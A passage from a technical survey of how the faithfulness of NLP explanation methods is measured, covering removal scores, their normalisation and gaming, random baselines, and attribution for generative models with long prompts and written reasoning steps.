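| SNLI sentence pairs | Gradient | 18.7% | 50.7% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Integrated gradients | −13.9% | 56.7% |
| bAbI-3 story questions | Gradient | 73.0% | 34.0% |
| bAbI-3 story questions | Integrated gradients | 25.9% | −27.9% |

For RoBERTa, integrated gradients did best on reviews and sentence pairs but worst on the story questions, although the confidence interval for the story questions is very wide. Testing only on IMDb would not have revealed this difference. Integrated gradients also took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient.

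Retraining also has drawbacks. The scores describe what models of a certain design can learn from masked data, so they do not apply to the particular model a user wants explained. The researcher must also train a model at every step and explain every text in the dataset, which Madsen and colleagues consider infeasible for SHAP and difficult for large language models.

Masking can even reveal the label. If an explanation method marks "bad" as evidence for a negative label, the researcher masks the word in negative reviews, but it stays visible in positive ones ("not bad at all"). A retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but cannot make it look more faithful.

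### Fine-tuning once, with random masks

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid the leak by masking words at random during training. They fine-tune one copy of the model on texts with up to a fixed share of the words missing, and use that copy to score every explanation method. The same limit applies when they remove words for the test. The number they remove is the smaller of

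α × (words in the explanation) and β × (words in the text),

where α is the share of the explanation they want to remove and β is the limit used in fine-tuning. Suppose the explanation consists of the top 100 words of a 200-word review, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. Half of the explanation would be 50 words, but the limit is 20, so they draw 20 words at random from the 100. The score is the resulting loss of accuracy, and the test never removes a larger share of a text than the model saw missing in training.

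Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation method's output, so they knew how the degraded versions should rank. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier scores did on images, time series and text. The ordinary removal score sometimes ranked random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

This check assumes that the original method was faithful, since noise cannot make a useless explanation much worse. The masked texts are also still given to a fine-tuned copy rather than the model being explained, and fine-tuning may change which words the copy relies on. The difference between the two models should be smaller than in ROAR, which trains a new model at every step.

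### Blanking part of a word's vector

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) introduced the soft scores used in EvalxNLP. Instead of removing whole words, these scores set some of the numbers in each word's vector to zero, depending on the word's importance score. BERT's base version represents a token with 768 numbers. If "great" has an importance score of 0.8, soft comprehensiveness sets each number to zero with a probability of 0.8, so about 614 of them become zero. For a "the" with a score of 0.05, about 38 do. Soft sufficiency instead keeps about 614 numbers for "great" and 38 for "the". The soft scores don't require choosing how many words belong to the explanation, and two methods that choose the same top words but score them differently no longer get identical results.

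Zhao and Aletras judged the scores by how often a real explanation scored better than a random one for the same text. This happened in 52.9% of cases with soft comprehensiveness and 39.4% with the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% with the soft version and 34.9% with the ordinary one. The soft scores did better in 16 of 18 comparisons across explanation methods and datasets.

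These figures are low, since a coin toss would pick the real explanation half the time. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, because the formulas set every negative drop to zero and a tie counts as a failure. Some of the real explanations may also have been no more faithful than random ones. Even so, soft comprehensiveness is weak evidence about any single text. A half-blank vector may also be unlike the inputs the model was trained on, although it resembles the effect of dropout, a training technique that blanks random parts of a network.

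### Training the model for the test

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) proposes starting earlier, with the training of the language model itself. It calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes under an intervention such as masking a word, and if the model learned to handle that kind of intervention in training. Ordinary removal tests usually fail the second condition.

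They built an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to meet both. It is a diffusion language model, trained to restore texts with varying shares of their tokens masked, so a prompt with masked words is a normal input for it. A token's attribution is the change in an output word's score when that token is masked.

For a single token, the first condition holds automatically, because the attribution is the measured effect. Predicting the effect of masking several tokens together is harder. The earlier model scored "not good" as −1, "good" as 1, and "not" or an empty text as 0. Masking "good" raises the score by 1 and masking "not" raises it by 2, so the attributions predict a rise of 3 when both words are masked, but the actual rise is 1. Training on masked text makes the model's response meaningful, but it does not make the effects of separate words sum to their joint effect. A claim of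 faithfulness in this sense therefore has to state which interventions it covers.

The loss in capability seems moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. However, someone explaining Llama or GPT cannot change how it was trained, so for most models in use today this approach provides a standard for judging tests but not a fix.

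### Different models, different ceilings

Even if masking did no damage, AOPC scores (the average drop in the model's output as words are removed in order of importance) would not be comparable between models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two linear models that each sum the contributions of four words and output 1.0 for the same text. Its version of AOPC removes one word at a time until none is left.

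| | Contributions, largest first | Total drop after each removal | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are perfect, but model B's scores higher because that model relies mostly on one word. Interactions between words also affect the score. If a model needs only one of two words, removing the first has no effect, whereas if it needs both, removing the first has the full effect. In another pair of four-word examples, the best possible score was 0.6 for a model with "either" rules and 0.925 for one with "both" rules.

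The repair is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the words could achieve for that model and text, and to report where the explanation falls between them:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The perfect explanations of models A and B then both score 1. Trying every ordering is possible only for very short texts, since even 12 words have 479 million orderings. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orderings one word at a time and keeps only the few most promising at each step.

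On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on IMDb and about 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues list eleven published studies that compare AOPC between models without this correction. The list includes Chrysostomou and Aletras's study of review domains and the paper by Hase and colleagues. The same objection applies to Hase and colleagues' comparison of models trained with and without masked texts.

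To see how much the correction matters, they compared the rankings before and after normalisation, using eight explanation methods and twelve models. The table gives Kendall rank correlations, where 1 means the ranking did not change.

| Texts | Ranking models: comprehensiveness | Ranking methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking models: sufficiency | Ranking methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
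| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalising changed the rankings of models more than the rankings of methods, except for sufficiency on SNLI. This is because every method has the same lowest and highest possible scores for a given model and text, so normalising cannot change the methods' order. It can change their order only in the average over many texts, because it gives some texts more weight. Comparing explanation methods on a single model is therefore fairly safe without normalising.

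Normalising takes a lot of computation. With a beam of five orderings, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on one high-end processor. Models trained on AG News needed a beam of 1,000, or more than a million model runs for a 37-word news item. The search also works by masking words, so if a model handles masks badly, the highest score found may partly measure how easily masking disrupts the model.

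### Higher scores for the same explanations

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good once people try to optimize it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, demonstrated this on ERASER by adding a second BERT model to the original BERT classifier. The second model detects whether an input is an ordinary text, a text without its explanation, or an explanation alone. Ordinary texts go to the original classifier. The system reports zero confidence in the predicted label if the explanation is missing, and full confidence if the input is only the explanation.

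The labels and the explanations of ordinary film reviews remained the same, but comprehensiveness rose steeply:

| Explanation | Original classifier | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, random words scored far higher than LIME did without it, and attention rose from last to first among the three real methods. The trick works because broken texts are easy to recognize. On the film reviews, the detector correctly identified the type of input 85% to 94% of the time.

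An honest developer would not install such a detector, but any training that happens to make a model less confident about incomplete texts will also raise comprehensiveness, whether or not the explanations have improved. This matters when a paper reports that a new training method improves explanation scores, but not when a researcher compares several explanation methods on the same unmodified classifier.

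An explanation method can also optimize the score directly. Hase and colleagues tried random search, which draws many sets of words, measures the sufficiency of each and keeps the best. It beat LIME on sufficiency. Random search is a reasonable way for a user to find a few words that are enough to keep the label. But its sufficiency score is not independent evidence that the method works, because the method used that score to choose the words.

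Training on masked texts does not prevent this kind of optimization. EVAL-X, an earlier proposal, trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can recover the correct label from the explanation alone. It is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the label, such as highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Hsia and colleagues passed this test by taking the classifier's predicted label and highlighting the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words highlighted, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass, and with 100 words it reached 92.4%.

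The classifier influenced which words this method highlighted only through its label. On film reviews, a list of typical opinion words can therefore pass a test designed to detect such shortcuts.

### Beating random words

Many papers since ERASER report removal scores without a random baseline. ERASER includes one but does not show whether a method's lead over it is larger than chance would produce.

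Basu and Chakraborty put the comparison into the score itself. Their framework, ICE, appeared in March 2026 with a benchmark called ICEBench. One of their examples is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model labels positive with a confidence of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the confidence is 0.72, and for an empty text it is 0.50. The two words therefore retain

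(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79,

or 79% of what the full text adds. ICE then repeats the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of words. If the explanation retains more than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%, where 50% is chance.

Basu and Chakraborty call that strong faithfulness, but a single text is not strong evidence, because by their formula the probability of doing this well by luck is (1 + 4) / (50 + 1), or nearly 10%. Their evidence comes from averaging over about 500 texts per dataset.

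They tested seven generative models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: SST-2, IMDb, e-SNLI and AG News. The explanations were the 20% of tokens that attention or gradients ranked highest. ICE takes out the other 80% in two ways. Deletion simply removes them. Replacement fills the gaps with stretches of text from other examples, after filtering out words that would give away a label, so that the result has a normal length and looks more like ordinary writing. These are the win rates for attention on two of the tasks:

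| Model | e-SNLI: deletion | e-SNLI: replacement | IMDb: deletion | IMDb: replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0% | 68.2% | 44.0% | 38.3% |
| LFM2 2.6B | 66.6% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.4% | 42.6% | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% | 74.0% | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3% | 77.5% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.1% | 67.5% | 83.8% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 63.7% | 65.5% | 84.6% | 80.5% |

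For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention looks excellent when words are deleted but worse than chance when they are replaced. On IMDb, this model and three others show the opposite pattern. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text, while replacement at least preserves its length. However, the borrowed replacement words may carry an opinion or contradict the other sentence of a pair.

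The 44-point drop is an outlier. Across the three tasks with short texts, the median gap between the two kinds of removal was 1.7 points. But a researcher who used only one kind would not know whether their case was typical.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50%. Fourteen of these used gradients and four used attention. In several SST-2 sentences, the gradient method for Llama 3.1 selected the word "a" instead of the adjectives and lost to every random set. Not all 18 are clear failures, because nine lie within five points of 50% and some of the confidence intervals Basu and Chakraborty report are about that wide.

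The lack of any correlation with human rationales on e-SNLI, described earlier, held for both attention and gradients in the three models they checked.

A random baseline controls for damage to the text only if random selections damage it as much as the explanation's selections do. An explanation that keeps a whole phrase, such as "a gorgeous movie", leaves readable text, while keeping the same number of random words usually leaves fragments. Part of the win rate may therefore be due to readability.

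Some of the models also could not do the task. In a separate test of different prompts, GPT-2 got 31% to 34% of the e-SNLI pairs right, about what guessing among three labels would give. The gradient's win rate ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% depending on the wording of the prompt. Win rates can also depend on the share of tokens kept. For GPT-2 on German texts, attention's win rate rose from 47.2% with the top 10% of tokens kept to 66.6% with the top half.

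The models are newer than ERASER's, but the texts are still reviews, news items and sentence pairs, each with one label from a short list. Using 50 random sets also makes the test take about 50 times as much computation as a single score, and Basu and Chakraborty have not tried it on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### What a removal score can support

The e-SNLI results for two Llama models show the kind of conclusion that these scores allow.

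| Model | Removal | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | deletion | 85.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | replacement | 74.0% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | deletion | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | replacement | 42.6% | 83.4% |

For Llama 3.1, the gradient beats attention however the other words are removed, so preferring the gradient is reasonable for this model and task. For Llama 3.2, the two methods are close with deletion but 41 points apart with replacement, so someone who tested only with deletion might have chosen attention.

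The two kinds of removal may both give correct results because they test different things. Deletion tests whether the chosen words are enough to predict the label on their own, and replacement tests whether they are enough when surrounded by unrelated words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution depends on a choice like this about what it means for a word to be absent, and proposes a checklist for reporting it. A removal score can support the claim that one method did better than another on a particular model. The claim is stronger if it holds for several kinds of removal and if both methods score better than randomly chosen words.

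## What review classifiers leave out of modern language models

Outside tests such as ICE, people mostly use generative models for tasks other than choosing a label. Suppose a tenant pastes a forty-page lease into a chatbot and writes, "Can I move out early? Keep it short." The model writes out a few steps of reasoning and then replies, "Yes, with 60 days' notice, but you would lose your deposit." Explaining this reply involves several difficulties that never arise with a film review, so even a perfect score on IMDb would not show whether a method can handle them.

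### What an explanation now has to cover

Different tokens in the reply have different causes. "60" probably depends on the notice clause and "deposit" on another clause, so a single heat map for the whole reply would mix the two sources. Zhao and Shan (2024) note in *ReAGent* that an attribution method has to produce a separate set of scores for every generated token, whereas a classifier needs only one set per text. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so "notice" depends little on the lease once "60 days'" has been generated. Review datasets avoid this problem even when the model is generative. For IMDb and SST-2, Huang and Chan prompted the model to answer with the single word "Positive" or "Negative".

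A language model's prompt mixes evidence with instructions, and often with worked examples to imitate. An instruction such as "Keep it short" affects the length of the reply but is not evidence about its subject. A review classifier receives only the review, and each word can only push towards the label or against it. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. A user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added "Explain like I'm five", and the model's reply began with a box of cookies. For one sentence of the reply, their method gave the request for a child's explanation a score of 0.82 and the question 0.18. An OpenAI model that scored the same prompt gave the request 0 and the question 0.70. The request explains the cookies and the question explains the topic,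 so the right scores depend on which feature of the sentence one wants to explain.

Part of an answer can come from the model's weights instead of the prompt. For example, the chatbot might add that landlords must usually return deposits within a month, even if that isn't in the lease. A sentiment classifier also uses its weights, since it learned in training that "superb" is praise, but the opinion it reports is in the review. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) expect a good attribution to assign a statement from the weights to no part of the prompt. Testing this requires cases where the correct explanation is that nothing in the input was responsible.

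Unlike BERT, which outputs only a label, many models now write intermediate steps before they answer. When a model answers a question about a lease, the "60 days" in its reply may come directly from a step in which it had already quoted the notice clause. An explanation that measures only direct influence on the reply would then miss the lease's influence.

Inputs have also become much longer than reviews. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes models that accept thousands to millions of tokens. Scoring every word of such an input takes a lot of computation, and few people would read the result, so most methods for long inputs score sentences or passages.

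Finally, a researcher who has trained a BERT classifier on reviews can inspect everything in it, but companies offer many of the strongest models only through an interface that returns text, sometimes with probabilities, and no gradients or attention weights. LIME still works through such an interface, but when Rezaee and colleagues adapted it to score the sentences of a prompt from generated text alone, it needed 1,000 queries for a typical prompt of about 15 sentences.

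### Reviews the model may have read before

Generative models learn from huge collections of web text, which may include the test itself. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines C4, a cleaned collection of web pages used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It describes two ways a dataset can end up in C4. Its texts may have been on the web all along, as with IMDb reviews, or someone may upload the finished dataset. The study searched C4 for exact copies of the test inputs in GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes SST-2. It distinguished copies of the text alone from copies that included the label, and found no labelled copies that resulted from people hosting datasets online.

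That is more reassuring for SST-2, whose labels came from paid readers, than for IMDb. The IMDb website shows a reviewer's star rating beside the review, so a web page could supply both the text and the label without anyone uploading the dataset. The same may be true of Yelp, although this is an inference from how the sites work, not a finding about C4.

It is harder to tell whether current models were trained on the test data. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) notes that test data can enter during fine-tuning or updates after release, as well as during pretraining. The paper considers it unrealistic to keep every test out of the pretraining data and recommends letting researchers search that data. If a company does not allow this, outsiders cannot rule out that its model was trained on IMDb, SST-2 or Yelp.

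A model's pre-training data may contain a review's text, its label or both. To separate these cases, *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) trains GPT-2 Small from scratch on three versions of a corpus: the original, one that adds the evaluation texts, and one that adds each text followed by the prompt and the correct label.

Each kind of memory could distort a test of explanations differently. If a model has memorized a review's label, an unusual character name might be enough to identify the review. Deleting "superb" would then not change the prediction, and a faithful explanation would highlight the name, which most readers would take for an error. If the model has memorized only the text, it might fill in deleted words from the ones that remain, which would lower the removal scores of every method. A model might also base its prediction partly on the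 film's title if other texts in its training data reported that critics loved the film. These effects are possible but unmeasured, and using fresh texts avoids the first two.

### Replacing words and comparing whole distributions

ReAGent, short for Recursive Attribution Generator, explains one generated token at a time. It starts with random importance scores for all the tokens before it. It then picks 30% of those tokens at random, replaces them with words that RoBERTa predicts for the same positions, and measures how far the probability of the generated token falls. The replaced tokens gain importance if the probability falls, and the others lose the same amount. For a fall from 0.6 to 0.2, the change is

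ln((1 + 0.4) / (1 − 0.4)) = 0.85

on a logarithmic scale. ReAGent repeats this with new random selections. It stops once it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and the model still ranks the original token among its three likeliest continuations.

In one of Zhao and Shan's examples, a traveller arrives in Tennessee, has a phone call with her husband and is "staying in my favorite city". GPT-2 continues the text with "Nashville". ReAGent gives high scores to "Tennessee" and "city", while integrated gradients also gives weight to the irrelevant sentence about the phone call.

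RoBERTa's replacements keep the text closer to ordinary writing than deletion does, and ReAGent needs only the model's probabilities. But ReAGent took 108 to 364 steps on average, depending on the model, to explain a single token. Explaining a 100-token reply would take more than 10,000 steps.

To score explanations of generated text, Zhao and Shan adapted the soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which blank out parts of the input according to each token's importance score. The original versions track the probability of one label. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, almost any damage to the input can push the probability of one particular token close to zero, so the score hardly separates good explanations from bad ones. Zhao and Shan therefore compare the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary before and after the damage, using the Hellinger distance:

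H(P, Q) = √(½ × Σ(√p − √q)²),

where p and q are a token's probabilities before and after, and the sum covers every token. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. If "Nashville" falls from 0.64 to 0.36 and "Memphis" rises from 0.36 to 0.64, the distance is 0.2.

The two scores compare this distance with the effect of blanking the entire input:

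Soft-NC = H(important tokens removed) / H(everything blanked)

Soft-NS = (H(everything blanked) − H(important tokens kept)) / H(everything blanked).

Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness, and Soft-NS measures sufficiency, with negative values set to zero. Suppose blanking everything changes the output by 0.8, removing mainly the important tokens changes it by 0.5, and keeping mainly those tokens changes it by 0.2. Soft-NC is then 0.63 and Soft-NS is 0.75. Higher is better for both, unlike ERASER's sufficiency, for which lower is better. For longer outputs, Zhao and Shan score every fifth token and average the results.

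They tested ReAGent and seven other methods on six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The three tasks, none of which used reviews, were to supply a related word, as in the Tennessee example, to answer a "why" question about a short story (TellMeWhy), and to continue a biography (WikiBio). They report each score as the logarithm of its ratio to the score of random importance values, so zero means no better than random. ReAGent's average sufficiency was between 1.02 and 1.14 on every task, while six of the other seven methods were below zero on TellMeWhy. On the related-word task, ReAGent's comprehensiveness was 5.40, against 1.87 for integrated gradients, the next best. If the logarithm is natural, 5.40 means a score more than 200 times that of random values, a gap so large that the score may not measure only the quality of the explanations.

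### Why random scores looked good

Huang and Chan found that the soft scores also depend on how large a method's importance values are. A token with an importance of 0.9 has a 90% chance of surviving the sufficiency test, so a method that gives every token a high value keeps most of the text. Random values between 0 and 1 average one half and therefore keep about half the words. These are the uncorrected results for Llama 3.1 8B on IMDb:

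| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |

Random values came second on sufficiency, far ahead of the gradient methods, because they kept about 80 words and the gradient methods kept about 20. They had no such advantage on comprehensiveness.

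The correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π, by raising all of a method's importance values to a power chosen so that their average equals π. Suppose four words have values of 0.81, 0.49, 0.09 and 0.01, which would keep 1.4 words on average. If π is 0.5, the power is one half, and the square roots are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which keep two words on average. The words' importance ranking stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

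The paper that introduced Grad-ELLM used five datasets: IMDb, SST-2, the yes/no questions of BoolQ, TellMeWhy and WikiBio. With the correction, random values had the lowest average sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral, and Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness for both. For one of the two models, though, Grad-ELLM's lead comes entirely from BoolQ, where scores run from 1.6 to 2.4, while scores on the other four datasets are all below 0.82. On those four, its average is only the fourth best of the eight methods.

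ReAGent had the lowest average sufficiency of the eight methods for both models, which seems to contradict Zhao and Shan's results. But Huang and Chan limited it to 32 steps to save time, far fewer than it usually took in the original tests, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ReAGent performs without that limit.

The corrected scores also suggest that it is hard to tell good explanations from bad ones using reviews. For Llama 3.1 70B, three gradient-based methods had lower sufficiency than random values on IMDb, but every method beat random values by at least 0.11 on TellMeWhy and WikiBio.

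Most methods beat random values only when more than half of the words remained (π > 0.5). Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the models need the surrounding context or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. Either way, the result provides little support for looking at the few highest-scoring words, as users usually do.

### Passing credit through the model's own steps

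Common ways of explaining a generated answer add up the direct influence of each part of the prompt and ignore the text generated in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a framework that includes this text. CAGE can use any attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on everything before it. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. These influences form a graph with arrows from earlier sentences to later ones, and CAGE passes credit backwards along the arrows until all of it reaches the prompt.

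Take the problem "Ann buys 3 boxes of 4 pens. She gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". Suppose the sentence about boxes has 0.9 of the influence on the first step, and the sentence about giving pens away has 0.1. Suppose also that the first step has 0.8 of the influence on the answer, and the sentence about giving pens away has the other 0.2 directly. If only direct influence on the answer counts, the sentence about boxes scores 0. CAGE also counts influence through the first step, so it gives that sentence 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the sentence about giving pens away 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

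Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The first task was to list three of nine facts from the prompt. The second was to solve school arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. The third was MorehopQA, whose questions require combining facts and then reasoning about them. One asks how many letters are between the first and last letters of a film director's first name.

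Coverage, measured on the arithmetic problems, is the share of relevant sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The largest gain was for ReAGent on the smaller Qwen model, from 0.196 to 0.458. In removal tests, which blank out prompt sentences in order of importance, CAGE improved all 80 results reported for the three tasks. The average gain was 16% on arithmetic and 11% on the other two tasks, though a few gains were as small as 0.001.

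The coverage results are weaker evidence than the removal results. The key lists the sentences a person needs to solve the problem, and coverage is scored as if the model relied on them about equally, so the score partly measures plausibility. A faithful explanation of a model that relied heavily on one sentence would lose points. The inserted sentences were also easy to rule out, since they read "Unrelated sentence." Even with CAGE, the best average coverage was 0.635.

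CAGE discards negative scores, so it cannot show that a sentence counted against an answer. Walker and Ewetz argue that passing negative scores through the graph would make the results unstable. They describe the graph as an abstraction, not a picture of the model's internal computation. It traces influence between pieces of text but does not show whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

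*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise treats each reasoning step as both an output and an input. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, its method AttriCoT scored 15–30% better than an earlier method, Thought Anchors, and 70–165% better than asking a language model which steps mattered.

### Finding the passage behind a statement

ContextCite attributes a chosen statement in a reply to the sentences in the supplied documents that caused the model to make it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish these sources from sources that support the statement. For example, if a model misreads a clause in a lease and gets the notice period wrong, that clause caused the answer even though nothing in the lease supports it.

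It works much like LIME, but it leaves out whole sentences, each with a 50% chance, and fits its linear model to the log-odds of the original statement. It uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. A few altered copies of the text are enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 copies were enough, whereas leaving out one sentence at a time would take 98 runs.

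Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how much the log-probability of the statement falls when the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences are removed. They also used the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the actual effects of random removals and the effects predicted from the scores. They tested up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA (questions about Wikipedia articles), HotpotQA (questions that require several documents) and CNN/DailyMail (news articles to summarise). For Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 copies matched or beat attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and leaving out one sentence at a time. Attention came close for Llama but did badly for Phi-3-mini.

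Removing whole sentences also does less damage than removing half the words of a review, because the remaining text is still readable. But ContextCite is trained on the effects of random removals, and the linear datamodeling score measures how well it predicts those effects, so the test closely resembles its training. A more independent check used documents with a hidden instruction that changed the model's answer, much like a planted cue. ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95% of the time.

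Long inputs make two old problems more common. If two passages give the same release date for a television series, leaving out either one changes little, so both look unimportant. If one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither shows on its own that Alice is taller than Charlie, so testing each passage alone misses the importance of both. Shapley values handle both cases, but Wang and colleagues found that they take too much computation for long inputs.

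The TracLLM method narrows the search instead. To find the five most important of 200 passages, it can divide them into ten groups of 20, score the groups, keep the best five and split each of those in half. It repeats the scoring and splitting until each group contains a single passage, which takes about six rounds. TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% or so of a passage's measured effects, because a passage may help only when another is present, as the sentence about Alice and Bob does with the one about Bob and Charlie. The resulting score indicates how much a passage can matter in favourable combinations, rather than its average effect.

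### When the weights already hold the answer

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite, TracLLM and two other methods on questions whose answers a model might already know. They built a dataset of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with three passages from texts used to fine-tune the model and three from other texts. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning shows how the scores change when the same knowledge is also in the weights.

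The rankings changed a great deal after fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the rankings before and after was 0.36 to 0.43 for the four methods, on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had learned from, and concluded that the methods could not do this.

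They regard the changed rankings as a failure, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows its contents. But if an explanation should report what the model relied on, a low score is correct when a fine-tuned model no longer needs the passage, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues would expect one. In practice, users can't tell whether a low score means that the passage doesn't support the answer or that the model didn't need it. A tenant checking the chatbot's answer might discard the clause that confirms it, since that clause could score low if the model would have given the same answer without it.

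Trinh and colleagues also measured accuracy before fine-tuning, once with only the top passages and once with those passages removed. For Llama 3 8B, removing TracLLM's top passage eliminated 75% of the accuracy that the passages had added, but removing its top two eliminated only 38%. Removing more evidence should normally reduce accuracy at least as much, so these figures may be noisy.

Rezaee and colleagues met the same problem when they asked models to write biographies from lists of facts. Removing the facts behind a sentence had a limited effect, which they attribute to models producing plausible text from memory. Their method avoids repeated queries by learning which prompt sentences tend to go with which replies. Training takes 20,000 queries, as many as their version of LIME needs to explain 20 prompts, and later explanations need none. They describe the method as observational,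 not causal, and because it learns from patterns across many replies, it may identify what usually matters instead of what mattered for a particular reply.

Their results also show how little closed models have been tested. For GPT-4o-mini, they report how well the explanations agreed with other language models' judgments of which sentences mattered, which tests plausibility. They ran the removal tests on Llama and Gemma, and did not fix how many sentences each method selected, so the problem Huang and Chan found with retained words may recur.

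| Study | Output explained | Input | Separates prompt from weights | Traces written reasoning | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Shan | words and short continuations | 35–50 tokens | no | no | 6.7 billion parameters |
| Huang and Chan | labels and short continuations | reviews, passages, short prompts | no | no | 70 billion |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | single statements | articles and sets of documents | no | no | 8 billion |
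| Walker and Ewetz | listed facts and final answers | facts, arithmetic problems, short documents | no | yes | 8 billion |
| Trinh and colleagues | multiple-choice answers | six passages | yes | no | 32 billion |
| Rezaee and colleagues | single sentences | about 15 sentences | no | no | GPT-4o-mini (size undisclosed) |

Each of these studies tests something that can't be tested with review classifiers, but the tenant's question involves nearly all of these things at once. The study that traced written reasoning used fairly short prompts, while the studies of longer documents did not trace reasoning. Instructions and worked examples have been studied least. The "half a dozen" example includes an instruction, but there is no answer key for how much credit that instruction should get.

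## Testing whether an explanation lets someone predict the model

A good explanation should let its reader predict what the model does with other inputs. Researchers call this simulatability, and they test it by asking a reader for predictions and then running the model to check them. Suppose the tenant's chatbot justifies its reply by citing a clause that sets a 60-day notice period. If that clause is the real reason, the tenant can work out what the chatbot would say about a lease with a 90-day clause.

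The test works for any explanation a person can read, including the written explanations that removal scores cannot evaluate. It is also more demanding than checking whether an explanation agrees with human rationales.

### Choosing between two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tried a simple version of this test on the classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by their header words. They trained a second classifier on the same posts after removing many of the words that would not help classify other text. They tested both on 1,638 web pages about atheism or Christianity.

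| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

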